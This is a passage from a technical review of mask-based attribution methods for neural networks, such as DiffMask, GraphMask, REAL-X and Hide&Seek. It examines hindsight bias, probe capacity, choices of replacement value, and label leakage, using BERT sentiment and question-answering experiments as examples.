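Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran a parallel test on GraphMask, which applies the same idea to graph neural networks. These networks process items connected by edges, such as mentions of people and places across several documents. In each layer, every node receives a message along each of its edges and combines the messages into a new vector. GraphMask puts a gate on every message, and a closed gate replaces the message with a learned vector. A small classifier sets each gate using the message and the vectors of the sending and receiving nodes. The network has all this information when it computes the message, so the classifier has no "look-ahead".

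In the test, 6 to 12 nodes surround a central node, and each edge to the centre has a colour. A query names two colours, and a one-layer network has to predict whether the graph has more edges of the first colour than of the second. The network does this perfectly, which requires counting every edge of both colours and no others, so those edges are the correct explanation.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
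|---|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer (soft masks, one search per graph) | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, one search per graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck, shared predictor | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared predictor | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

A single black edge preserves the answer if the graph has more black edges than blue ones, and an empty graph preserves it otherwise. Erasure therefore finds only about one relevant edge in six. GraphMask uses the same gates and objective with and without a classifier shared across graphs, so the rise in F1 from 41.2 to 99.4 comes from sharing the classifier.

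A shared predictor isn't enough by itself, however. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also trained one without look-ahead for the information bottleneck, and it reached only 52.6. Integrated gradients reached 90.8 with no predictor at all. It doesn't minimise the size of the explanation, so it isn't pushed to discard redundant edges. Its errors arise because scores vary too much between graphs for one threshold to suit them all. Hindsight bias thus comes from minimising a mask separately for each input, and methods that don't minimise anything avoid it.

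Overlapping teams ran the digit and edge tests with nearly the same design, so the tests are closer to one line of evidence than two.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied GraphMask to a three-layer network that answers questions by combining several documents. It kept 27% of the edges and lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 58.6%. Replacing a random quarter of the kept edges lowered it further, to 55.2%, so at least some of them matter. The methods disagree sharply about which layer is important:

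| Layer | Accuracy points lost without the layer's edges | Share of attribution: GraphMask | Share of attribution: GNNExplainer | Share of attribution: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 25.9 | 51.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Middle | 17.4 | 28.8% | 11.9% | 33.0% |
| Top | 7.0 | 19.6% | 83.8% | 55.7% |

Without a shared predictor, GraphMask itself puts 91.0% of its kept edges in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom one. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that most of GNNExplainer's masks keep only edges that point to the predicted answer, which they attribute to hindsight bias. They argue that integrated gradients instead systematically underrates information that travels a long way through the network.

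The ranking of the layers by accuracy loss supports GraphMask, but the losses probably exaggerate the differences between layers. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed the edges of the bottom layer, accuracy fell 25.9 points to 33.1%, yet it was 45.2% when GraphMask masked every edge in all three layers. Removing less information should not reduce accuracy more, so part of the 25.9-point drop must come from upper layers receiving input unlike any in training.

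An ablation had suggested that coreference edges, which connect different mentions of the same thing, add little to this network. GraphMask still keeps some of them, and only 2.3% of those coincide with edges between identical strings, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset. Schlichtkrull and colleagues infer that the network relies on coreference only in the harder cases, where string matching fails. Edges with a small average effect can therefore still be used on a minority of inputs.

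### The answer without the question

In question answering, erasure can simply keep the answer, because the answer is part of the input. De Cao and colleagues give an example from a BERT model they fine-tuned to find answers in passages. The question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage mentions the San Jose State practice facility, the San Jose Marriott, Stanford University and the Santa Clara Marriott, and the correct answer is Stanford University.

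Exact erasure essentially keeps the answer and discards everything else, including the question. Given only "Stanford University", BERT outputs "Stanford University" because the input contains no other answer. BERT may still use the question when it is given the whole passage and has to choose between four places. The result is even odder than Feng and colleagues' reduced question, "did", because they left the passage intact.

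IBA and the method of Guan and colleagues also concentrate on the answer, which De Cao and colleagues attribute to optimising on one example at a time. Integrated gradients shows no clear pattern, and they suspect its blank input, a vector of zeros, doesn't suit word embeddings. DiffMask's scores, averaged over the layers, are higher for the words of the question, the mentions of practising in both sentences and all the candidate places. Without the shared predictor, its masks resemble those from erasure.

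A person would find DiffMask's heatmap the most sensible, but De Cao and colleagues reject that criterion, and nobody knows the correct attribution here. A more direct check would be to change the question to ask where the Panthers practised. If BERT switched to the San Jose facility, the question would clearly affect the answer, and an explanation that left it out would misdescribe BERT's reasoning.

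Plain removal works better when the evidence isn't redundant. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) tested attribution methods on prompts that teach a language model a rule through examples. Most of the examples fit more than one rule, and one critical example determines which rule applies. With ten examples in the prompt, removing them one at a time generally identified the critical example more accurately than gradients or attention weights did. The critical example had no substitute, so removing it changed the prediction.

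### What the probe may work out for itself

DiffMask's remedy itself assumes that the model "knows" at a given layer whatever a probe can predict from that layer's states. The idea comes from work on probing classifiers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how they learn to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations, and reviews the limitations that researchers have found.

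The best-known objection is that a capable probe may work out the property itself. Earlier researchers had treated probes as instruments that only register what is there. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that a probe's results also depend on its own ability to learn the task. Hewitt and Liang measure this ability by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same probe to predict those labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe predicts random labels almost as well as parts of speech, its success is weak evidence about the representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check against this problem.

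Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, at similar accuracy. DiffMask's classifiers have a hidden layer, and De Cao and colleagues' published experiments don't include a control task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) generalizes this worry. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, and if different sentences always get different vectors, it doesn't lose any either. BERT's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. In terms of information, probing for a property is no different from learning the task from scratch.

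From the first attention layer on, a single token's vector may be enough to identify the whole sentence. A sufficiently powerful probe could then perform the remaining layers' computation itself and drop a token at layer 1 that BERT rules out only at layer 14. The layer at which the probe drops a token would depend as much on the probe's power as on what BERT has computed so far. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends always using the best possible probe, but such a probe would erase the differences between layers that DiffMask is supposed to reveal.

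De Cao and colleagues can reply that their probe is shallow and that changing its architecture made little difference to the results. If the tokens were dropped mainly because of the probe's own computation, one would expect a larger probe to drop them noticeably earlier. This is somewhat reassuring, although similar architectures may share the same bias.

Measuring effort would address the objection more directly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the model's representations. The message is short if the probe predicts the labels well, and longer if the probe needs a lot of effort to do so. DiffMask has no fixed labels to send, but one could compare how many training sentences the classifier at each layer needs before its masks meet the limit on the change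 in output.

### Rules about words

A probe may also learn regularities of the dataset. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can learn to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. DiffMask could learn the same shortcut because its classifiers read the token's embedding at every layer.

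There are signs of this in question answering, where De Cao and colleagues find that DiffMask on average drops conjunctions using only the embeddings, before BERT has computed anything about the sentence. The vector for "and" comes from a table and contains nothing about the question. They suggest that BERT can fill in such words because it learned to predict missing words during pre-training. That may well be right, but it's a fact about BERT as a whole. The probe picked it up from many reruns of the model, not from anything BERT had computed at the embedding layer.

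*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to control for such shortcuts. The researchers use probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average gap in AUROC, a measure of how well a probe ranks successful states above failed ones, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

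For DiffMask, the corresponding control would compare occurrences of the same word. If the probe can distinguish sentences where masking "film" changes BERT's prediction from sentences where it doesn't, the information comes from the sentence and not from the word.

Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that representations can help even when the labels are random, because a vector that identifies a word gives the probe what it needs to look up that word's label. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task without help from the representations.

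Unlike an ordinary probe, DiffMask's probe is tested on the model itself. A part-of-speech probe can be accurate even if the model never uses parts of speech. If DiffMask's probe drops a token that BERT needs, the output changes, and training corrects the probe. So the objections about capacity and shortcuts cast doubt on the claims about which layer BERT uses to determine that a token is unnecessary, but not on whether the masks preserve the output.

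### Masks that keep too much

A shared predictor can also make the opposite error to erasure, giving a high score to a word that the classifier didn't use. The imaginary classifier that stops at the first opinion word never reaches "excellent" in "a wonderful film with an excellent cast". But a probe that reads only embeddings has to keep "excellent", because the prediction for "an excellent film" depends on it.

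More generally, a probe keeps a token whenever it can't detect that the token is dispensable. The model may rely on the token, it may not yet have determined whether it needs the token, or the relevant information may sit at another position, where a classifier that reads one position at a time can't find it. In the counting task, the score for the 3s at the embedding layer is high because information about the query hasn't reached them yet. The score reflects the network's progress, and it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that the network uses the 3s to count. De Cao and colleagues avoid this mistake by interpreting the score to mean that the model can't yet discard the 3s.

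### A predicted mask still shows only sufficiency

Suppose that every review containing "excellent" also contains "wonderful". A probe for the additive classifier can then learn to drop "excellent" everywhere. In the example sentence, this changes the output by 0.039 nats, far below the limit of 0.5, and it saves a gate each time. The rule works across the whole dataset and needs no look-ahead. Yet the classifier used "excellent" for half of its score in each of those reviews.

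The shared predictor therefore protects against hindsight bias only when the redundancy varies from one input to the next and can't be detected from the layer's states. The digits and the coloured edges meet this condition because the examples vary enough that no fixed rule about which 8 or which edge to keep will work. Many words in natural text regularly occur together, so the protection there is only partial.

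De Cao and colleagues claim more than their masks on hidden states can show. They write that a state with a near-zero score "is not used for prediction", since the probe drops it on average. Schlichtkrull and colleagues similarly claim that no edge outside the kept subgraph influences the network's predictions. Both claims hold for the run with the mask, where the dropped parts are absent. For the original run, both groups infer that a part wasn't used because it wasn't needed. A shared predictor makes that inference safer, because one rule has to work for many inputs, but the inference still depends on the assumption that the model doesn't use what it could do without.

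## Replacement values and masks that carry the answer

Whether a model can do without a word depends on what replaces it. In the additive classifier, "wonderful" and "excellent" contribute 3 points each, and the earlier calculations assumed that the replacement vector b contributes nothing. Changing b changes the smallest mask, even though the classifier stays the same. If b adds 6/7 of a point at each masked position, the seven-word sentence scores 6 with every word masked, the same as with none masked, so the smallest mask keeps nothing. If b subtracts 2 points at each masked position, hiding three neutral words lowers the score to 0 and changes the output by 0.68 nats, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. The smallest mask then has to keep five words, three of which contribute nothing.

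### What the model receives in place of a word

| Replacement | What the model receives | Why it may be unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Normally no word has this vector |
| Mean | The average of many vectors | It lies between real words, and a masked passage becomes a row of identical vectors |
| Noise | Random numbers of typical size | Each number is plausible, but the combination may match no real input |
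| Learned vector | Whatever vector lowers the training cost | Nothing ties it to real inputs |
| [MASK] token | A special token's vector | Many models never met the token in training, or not in the task at hand |

De Cao and colleagues learn the replacement vector b because a zero vector may carry information. Berman and colleagues ran into this problem in practice with a genomic classifier that averages the transformer's outputs over all positions. When every input token was set to zero, the classifier did not give all classes equal probabilities, so they had to apply the mask a second time, to the transformer's output, before averaging.

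Replacing text with its mean embedding can do more damage than replacing it with blank tokens. *OmniTrace* (2026), a method that traces a multimodal model's answers to parts of the input, includes a test that hides one random passage of text. Using the mean lowered log-probability by 1.70 nats per token whichever passage was hidden, while blank tokens lowered it by 0.03. A typical token kept 18% of its former probability with the mean and 97% with blank tokens. A mask search with a limit of 0.5 nats per token could never hide a passage with the mean, so it would report every passage as necessary. For video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results, so a replacement that works for one kind of input can fail for another.

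### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

A common objection to removing features is that a prediction may fall either because information is missing or because the input is unlike the training data, and we can't tell which. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because the features changed and so did its prediction, and a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

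Hase and colleagues base their own objection on people's expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing the word with [MASK] always produces the same input, a lone [MASK], which the training data never contained. The model's output for that input depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, so every explanation depends on them too.

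Their remedy is to make masked inputs familiar to the model during training. They add a second copy of every example to each training batch, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens and leaving the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to masked inputs. They also compared five ways of removing tokens, including deleting them and hiding them from attention. Some produced more familiar inputs than others, but the extra training helped much more than the choice of method. Because the extra training produces a new model, it can't be used to explain one already in use.

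Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply this idea during pre-training in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after [MASK] has replaced random tokens. Each training sequence has a noise level t between 0 and 1, and [MASK] replaces each token with probability t, so training includes both almost intact and almost fully masked sequences. A token's score is the drop in the output's logit (its value before conversion to a probability) when [MASK] replaces the token. Madsen and colleagues require, as a condition of faithfulness, that training covered the kind of change the explanation relies on.

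For such a model, [MASK] is a natural blank, but it means "some word belongs here", and the model has learned to predict which. In "a [MASK] film with an excellent cast", it may well infer a favourable adjective. The score of "wonderful" therefore measures what the word adds to the rest of the sentence, and it is still lower when other words supply the same evidence.

Ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token, which gives [MASK] no meaning. Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual replacements, including zero vectors and arbitrary masks, are unfamiliar to these models. Two other papers from 2026, by overlapping teams, view [MASK] more favourably. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, hold that zero and mean replacements add artificial signals, whereas [MASK] avoids unfamiliar inputs. Wang, Qin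 and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, make the same claim and apply it to GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA. All three models are next-token predictors, so the example of the word classifier seems to count against this claim, because a special token is a suitable replacement only if training made it one.

When there is no natural blank value, researchers can check how much the choice of replacement matters. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), on attribution for language models, repeats its benchmark with padding tokens instead of zero vectors. One of its own methods remained best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The new test avoided start and end markers because attention can concentrate on them regardless of the text, but Qwen's padding token is also an end marker.

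*XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, still uses zero vectors but adds a control. It compares the effect of zeroing the highest-ranked token with the average effect of zeroing 20 random ones. Both effects include the damage that zeroing any token causes, so the difference between them better reflects the highest-ranked token's own role.

### A replacement vector that learns the answer

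Learning b removes the need to guess a good blank, but it has its own risk. De Cao and colleagues show this risk in an ablation (an experiment that switches off parts of a method) on the hidden states of their BERT sentiment classifier.

The full method's heatmaps show a clear structure in which the states of the special markers matter most. When De Cao and colleagues dropped amortization and optimised everything for a single example, the method masked all the hidden states at every layer they examined. When they also stopped learning the replacement vector, the method struggled to find any meaningful pattern.

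The middle result follows from the objective. If every gate at a layer is exactly closed, the hidden states are blocked and each position holds the same vector b, so the layers above receive no information about the sentence except its length. Gradient descent can still put the answer in b by choosing its 768 numbers so that those layers turn the identical copies into the original class probabilities. No gate is open and the output hardly changes, so the objective is as low as it can be.

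A vector shared across the whole dataset can't do this, because it would have to produce "positive" for one review and "negative" for the next. But it can still bias the classifier towards one class. If b pushes the classifier towards "positive", positive reviews need few open gates, while the mask has to keep enough evidence in negative reviews to overcome the push.

De Cao and colleagues conclude that DiffMask needs both amortization and the learned vector. However, they report only three of the four settings, leaving out amortization with a fixed vector. The ablation shows that a learned vector is dangerous for a single example, but without the fourth setting it doesn't show that the shared predictor needs one. The collapse isn't inevitable either, since masks optimised separately for each sentence still kept almost a third of the words in the comparison with exact search.

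### A mask whose shape gives away the class

A mask can also reveal the answer through its choice of positions, which is called label leakage. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train two networks together. A selector picks features for each input, and a predictor predicts the class from only those features. Two such methods are L2X and INVASE, which gives every feature its own on/off gate and penalizes each open gate.

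Suppose the selector works out the sentiment of a review by itself. For a positive review it keeps no words, and for a negative review it keeps the first word, whatever that is, as the explanation. The predictor learns that an entirely blank input means "positive" and that a word in first place means "negative". Together the two networks classify as well as the selector does alone, while keeping an average of half a word per review if the classes are balanced.

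Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favors masks that encode the answer. If the features fully determine the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features, then the optimal solution selects at most one feature per input. When the class is uncertain, the predictor can map each mask to a different set of class probabilities. A 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks, enough to encode these probabilities very precisely.

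On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly when L2X selected only one pixel per picture. The position of that pixel can tell the predictor which digit it is, because there are 784 possible positions and only ten digits.

To detect masks that encode the digit in the positions of the pixels they keep, Jethani and colleagues trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel was kept at random with probability one half. These positions are independent of the digit, so training doesn't teach the evaluator to infer the digit from them. Retraining a predictor on the selected pixels would miss the problem, because the new predictor could learn the same code.

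| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.8% | |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. BASE-X is a control that optimises its masks in the same way but trains the selector and predictor together. It selected few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s, much as the positive reviews above were left blank.

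The 11.4% figure is close to guessing, but EVAL-X isn't fully reliable on one-pixel masks. Its training keeps each pixel half of the time, so nearly all of its training pictures show 392 pixels, give or take 40. A one-pixel picture is therefore as far outside its training data as [MASK] is outside the word classifier's. The conclusion still holds because no single pixel's value could identify ten digits with 96% accuracy.

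### Features that steer the computation

Joint training can also hide a feature that decides which other features matter. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, cardiac imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk of death if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant kind of image. The predictor would infer which rule to apply from the kind of image, so troponin would never appear in an explanation, although it matters for every patient. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution always omits such features when each rule uses a different set of features.

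To test this, they generated data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas is used to compute the label from the other features. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method selected the eleventh feature, for three pairs of formulas.

| Formulas | REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 100 | 35.0 | 41.1 | 24.3 |
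| Pair 2 | 100 | 24.5 | 47.2 | 31.2 |
| Pair 3 | 100 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 61.5 |

The theory predicts zero for the jointly trained methods. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher figures to incomplete optimisation and, for L2X, to selecting enough features to leave room for unnecessary ones. Evaluating a method with its own predictor hides the omission. On the first pair, INVASE reached an AUROC of 0.803 with its own predictor, ahead of REAL-X at 0.782. Under EVAL-X, REAL-X was ahead, with 0.774 to INVASE's 0.740.

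### REAL-X

REAL-X separates the two networks. The predictor trains only on random masks, like EVAL-X, and maximises

E[ log q(y | x masked by r) ], with each rᵢ open with probability ½

where q is the predictor's probability for the label y. The selector then learns masks s that maximise

E[ log q(y | x masked by s) − λ · (number of open gates) ]

without any influence on the predictor's weights. A selector that keeps the first word of every negative review gains nothing, because the predictor never learned to read a lone first word as "negative". One can even finish training the predictor before the selector starts, and Jethani and colleagues report that this works about as well.

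The remedy has drawbacks. On the synthetic data, up to 10.7% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE. The predictor also has to work with every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Hase and colleagues raise a more basic objection to EVAL-X, that a separate evaluator may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model in use. The same objection applies to REAL-X if its predictor isn't the model being explained.

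On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. The ranking is evidence of plausibility, since the radiologists judged the regions and not the network, but here it agrees with EVAL-X.

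### Random draws instead of a fixed blank

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, trace the problem to the replacement value. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is 20°C or above. Temperature therefore matters every day. But two jointly trained networks can replace the temperature with 0 on every warm day and learn that 0 means "warm". The temperature then counts as unselected on those days, with no loss of accuracy. The mean would work equally well as a code, because the networks can recognise any fixed value that rarely occurs in real data.

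Hide&Seek trains its two networks together but removes the fixed value. The input to the predictor is

zⱼ = mⱼ · xⱼ + (1 − mⱼ) · x̂ⱼ

which is DiffMask's mixture, except that x̂ⱼ is a random draw from the values that feature j takes in the data. A masked temperature is now some other day's temperature, which the predictor can't distinguish from a real one. Ellinson and colleagues show that leakage is impossible if the mask is strictly on or off and each replacement comes from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. That distribution is hard to model, so in practice they draw each feature independently. To exploit this, the predictor would have to learn how the features normally vary together and notice combinations that don't fit.

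They prove that, with a fixed replacement, a jointly trained pair can drop a switch feature such as temperature at least as often as its more common side occurs, which is 50% of the time for a feature that is positive in half of cases. In their tests on the same kind of synthetic data, INVASE found the switch feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while the median for both REAL-X and Hide&Seek was 100%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of all important features, and would have found more than 99% if it had never missed the switch.

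Hide&Seek takes 5 seconds on this data, against 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. It still found the switch in more than 99.4% of cases when all the features were strongly correlated. But on credit card data with artificial labels and no switch feature, it found 67% of the important features in one setting, while INVASE found them all.

The masks are also soft, and Ellinson and colleagues count a feature as important if its mask value exceeds 0.5. If a feature and its replacement are both standard normal, a mask value of 0.4 still lets someone guess the feature's sign correctly 69% of the time. The experiments suggest that this rarely matters for the switch, but a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the feature was absent.

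### Leakage without a trained decoder

The codes described so far work only if the predictor learns to decode them. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a leak that doesn't require this learning. Many methods explain one class at a time and give low scores to evidence against that class. Suppose a discharge summary contains the words "denies chest pain" and the patient's predicted chance of readmission is 55%. An explanation for the class "readmitted" that omits "denies" may raise this prediction to 80%.

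If the method explains the true label, the selected features can predict that label better than the whole input does. For example, IBA's gates make ResNet-50 more accurate without changing its weights. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the method explains the predicted class instead, the selected features can't predict it better than the whole input on average. For particular inputs, the selected features can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is, so a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes might miss evidence against the prediction.

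They recommend "distribution-aware" methods, which favour masks that keep all class probabilities close to the originals. DiffMask's divergence also measures this, but its limit is loose. The change from 55% to 80% is a divergence of 0.16 nats, well within the 0.5 that De Cao and colleagues allow for sentiment. DiffMask's objective doesn't reward raising the probability, but DiffMask would still drop "denies" because that leaves one fewer gate open.

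### A comma for positive, a full stop for negative

Suppose a mask predictor keeps a single comma in every positive review and a single full stop in every negative one. A mask predictor that reads BERT's upper layers could learn to do this, since those hidden states may already reveal the class. A classifier trained alongside it would quickly learn to decode the punctuation. With a frozen classifier, the scheme would work only if the classifier already output "positive" for a comma and "negative" for a full stop when each is surrounded by blanks.

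The additive classifier gives neither mark any points, so with a neutral b both inputs get a probability of 0.5. For a review that originally scored 6, the divergence is 0.68 nats, and training would reject the mask. Freezing the model therefore blocks the constructions of the 2021 paper, in which the predictor adapts to the selector.

A real classifier might still respond as the code requires. Commas may have been slightly more common in positive training reviews, and this weak cue could decide the label when nothing else is left in the input. The mask would then show something true about the classifier, but not why it labelled a particular review positive. The response could also be an accident of the weights on an input unlike any in training. Training a mask predictor searches a huge number of masks for one that preserves the output while keeping little of the input, so it will find such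 accidents if they are common enough.

Besides the probe, training can adapt only the replacement vector b. In a transformer, b sits at every masked position and interacts with the token that stays, so gradient descent might find a b that makes the frozen layers amplify the difference between a comma and a full stop. However, one vector offers far less freedom than a whole predictor. De Cao and colleagues' results are also evidence against such a code, at least for sentiment, because DiffMask discarded punctuation from the input completely and kept adjectives and nouns.

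Features that determine which formula a model applies are a more serious problem for frozen models. Suppose a frozen model of the café applies one formula below 20°C and another from 20°C upwards, and 0 replaces a hidden temperature. The model then treats every masked day as cold, so the mask can drop the temperature on cold days without changing the prediction but has to keep it on warm days. Temperature would seem to matter only in warm weather, although the model compares it with 20°C every day. Amortization doesn't help, because dropping the temperature when it is low works across the whole dataset. Drawing replacement temperatures at random does help, because a cold day will sometimes receive a warm day's temperature and the wrong formula.

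Freezing the classifier also gives less protection if there is another trainable network between the mask and the classifier. In TimeX++, for example, the network that completes the masked series could learn to decode the mask.

Two quick checks can catch many of these cases. One is to keep the mask and replace b with something else, such as zeros, [MASK] or random words. If the mask kept real evidence, the output should stay the same for at least some of these replacements, but if the mask is a code that relies on one particular b, the output should change for all of them. The other check is to keep the mask and b but change the content that the mask keeps, for example by replacing "wonderful" with "terrible". If the output is still positive, the answer came mostly from the blanks or the shape of the mask.

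## Which layers settle the decision

DiffMask learns a separate mask for every layer of a model, so it can also give evidence about when a prediction forms. De Cao and colleagues use it in two ways. When the mask covers the input words, the probe reads the states up to layer ℓ, and the model runs again from the bottom on the masked sentence. This tests whether those states already show which words are dispensable. When the mask covers the states of layer ℓ, the model continues upwards from that layer. This tests which positions hold information that the layers above still need.

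Suppose a small transformer implements the additive classifier. Its first two layers compute the points of each word. Attention in layer 3 adds them up at the first position, which holds the start marker, and the output layer reads only that position. For "a wonderful film with an excellent cast", an input mask has to keep at least one adjective at every depth, because each rerun must compute the points again. It can drop the start marker if layer 3 collects the points at the first position regardless of the token there. A mask on the states of layer 3 instead keeps the state at the start marker, which now contains all 6 points, and drops the states at all seven words.

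Confusing the input mask with the state mask leads to false conclusions. A reader who takes the input mask to show where the model stores the answer would locate it at "wonderful" in layer 3, although the decision no longer depends on the hidden state there. Using the state mask to rank words would suggest that no word in the sentence mattered.

### Masking the states of one layer

State masks use the same kind of gates and the same limit on the divergence as input masks, but the mixture now applies to the states of layer ℓ:

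ĥᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = zᵢ · hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + (1 − zᵢ) · b⁽ˡ⁾

where b⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector learned for that layer. Without the product of votes, which lets input masks only shrink with depth, a layer may need more states than the layer below it. A rise in the number of kept states is therefore a real finding.

Each layer's state mask is also applied in a separate run of the model. The mask for layer 3 preserves the output when no later layer is masked, and so does the mask for layer 8, but training doesn't ensure that the output is preserved when both are applied in the same run. De Cao and colleagues plot the masks as a heatmap with one row per layer, which therefore doesn't necessarily show a path through the network, although it looks like one. CoIBA's shared gates aim to preserve the output when several layers are masked together.

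Other states may also hold the same information as a kept state. The classifier takes one state at a time as input, so it may keep duplicates from different positions.

### Sentiment in a 12-layer BERT

De Cao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT base for sentiment on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which they split into 8,544 training and 1,101 validation sentences. They then froze the classifier and trained both kinds of mask on it.

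| What the mask covers | Share masked | F1 on validation sentences | Standard deviation of scores over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 37.9% | |
| Input tokens | 46.3% | 38.3% | 0.05 |
| Hidden states | 67.6% | 38.9% | 0.03 |

The small increases in F1 could easily be chance on 1,101 sentences. More importantly, F1 doesn't fall even though two thirds of the states are gone. As with the input masks, a count of unchanged predictions would have been a better check.

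Across the validation set, BERT can do entirely without determiners, punctuation and pronouns as inputs, but it needs adjectives and nouns. The treebank includes human sentiment ratings for single words, and the probe keeps words rated strongly positive or negative through more layers than other words. De Cao and colleagues count this as evidence of plausibility only.

Inputs and hidden states differ most clearly at BERT's two special markers, the one at the start of the input and the separator at the end of each piece of text. The probe discards both as inputs, in one example sentence from the bottom layers on, yet they are the most important positions as hidden states. This makes sense for the start marker. Its input embedding is the same for every sentence, so the learned vector b can easily replace it, but the final classifier reads its last hidden state, which BERT has 12 layers to fill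 with information from the sentence.

Explanation methods can be checked against a known answer at the last layer, but not at the middle layers. Only the start marker's state feeds the classifier, so any correct method has to rank it highest in the last layer. DiffMask does this for 99% of the validation sentences and IBA for only 71%.

The separator is harder to explain because the classifier never reads it. De Cao and colleagues hypothesise that BERT uses attention to collect information from the sentence in the separator's state, up to the top layers, where almost all the other states become dispensable. However, attention can also concentrate on such markers regardless of the text, which is why *Jacobian Scopes* avoided them as replacements. If many attention heads in BERT put much of their weight on the separator, replacing its state with b could disturb them even if the state contained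 nothing about the sentence. Inserting the separator's state from a different review could distinguish the two explanations. If the prediction stays the same, the separator wasn't storing anything specific to the original review.

### Answers in a 24-layer BERT

For question answering, De Cao and colleagues downloaded a BERT-large model already fine-tuned on SQuAD. The model marks a stretch of the passage as the answer.

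On average, the input probe drops prepositions at the first layer, just after conjunctions. It usually keeps proper nouns until after layer 14 and punctuation until after layer 17. Nouns and proper nouns make up 84% of the answers in SQuAD, which is probably why the probe can't drop them early. Punctuation is the most important category here, although the sentiment classifier could do without it. De Cao and colleagues suggest that punctuation marks where sentences end, which helps to find an answer but not to classify sentiment. The same model family therefore needs different words for different tasks, and a result like "BERT ignores punctuation" holds only for one fine-tuned model.

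In the question about where the Broncos practised, one of the wrong candidates is the Santa Clara Marriott, where they stayed. The probe drops this hotel only at layers 13 to 16. This single example fits a pattern across the validation set, where the numbers of dispensable inputs and dispensable states both increase steeply around layers 13 and 14. De Cao and colleagues conclude that by then some states hold enough information for the answer. The agreement between the input and state masks is useful evidence because the product of votes affects only one of them.

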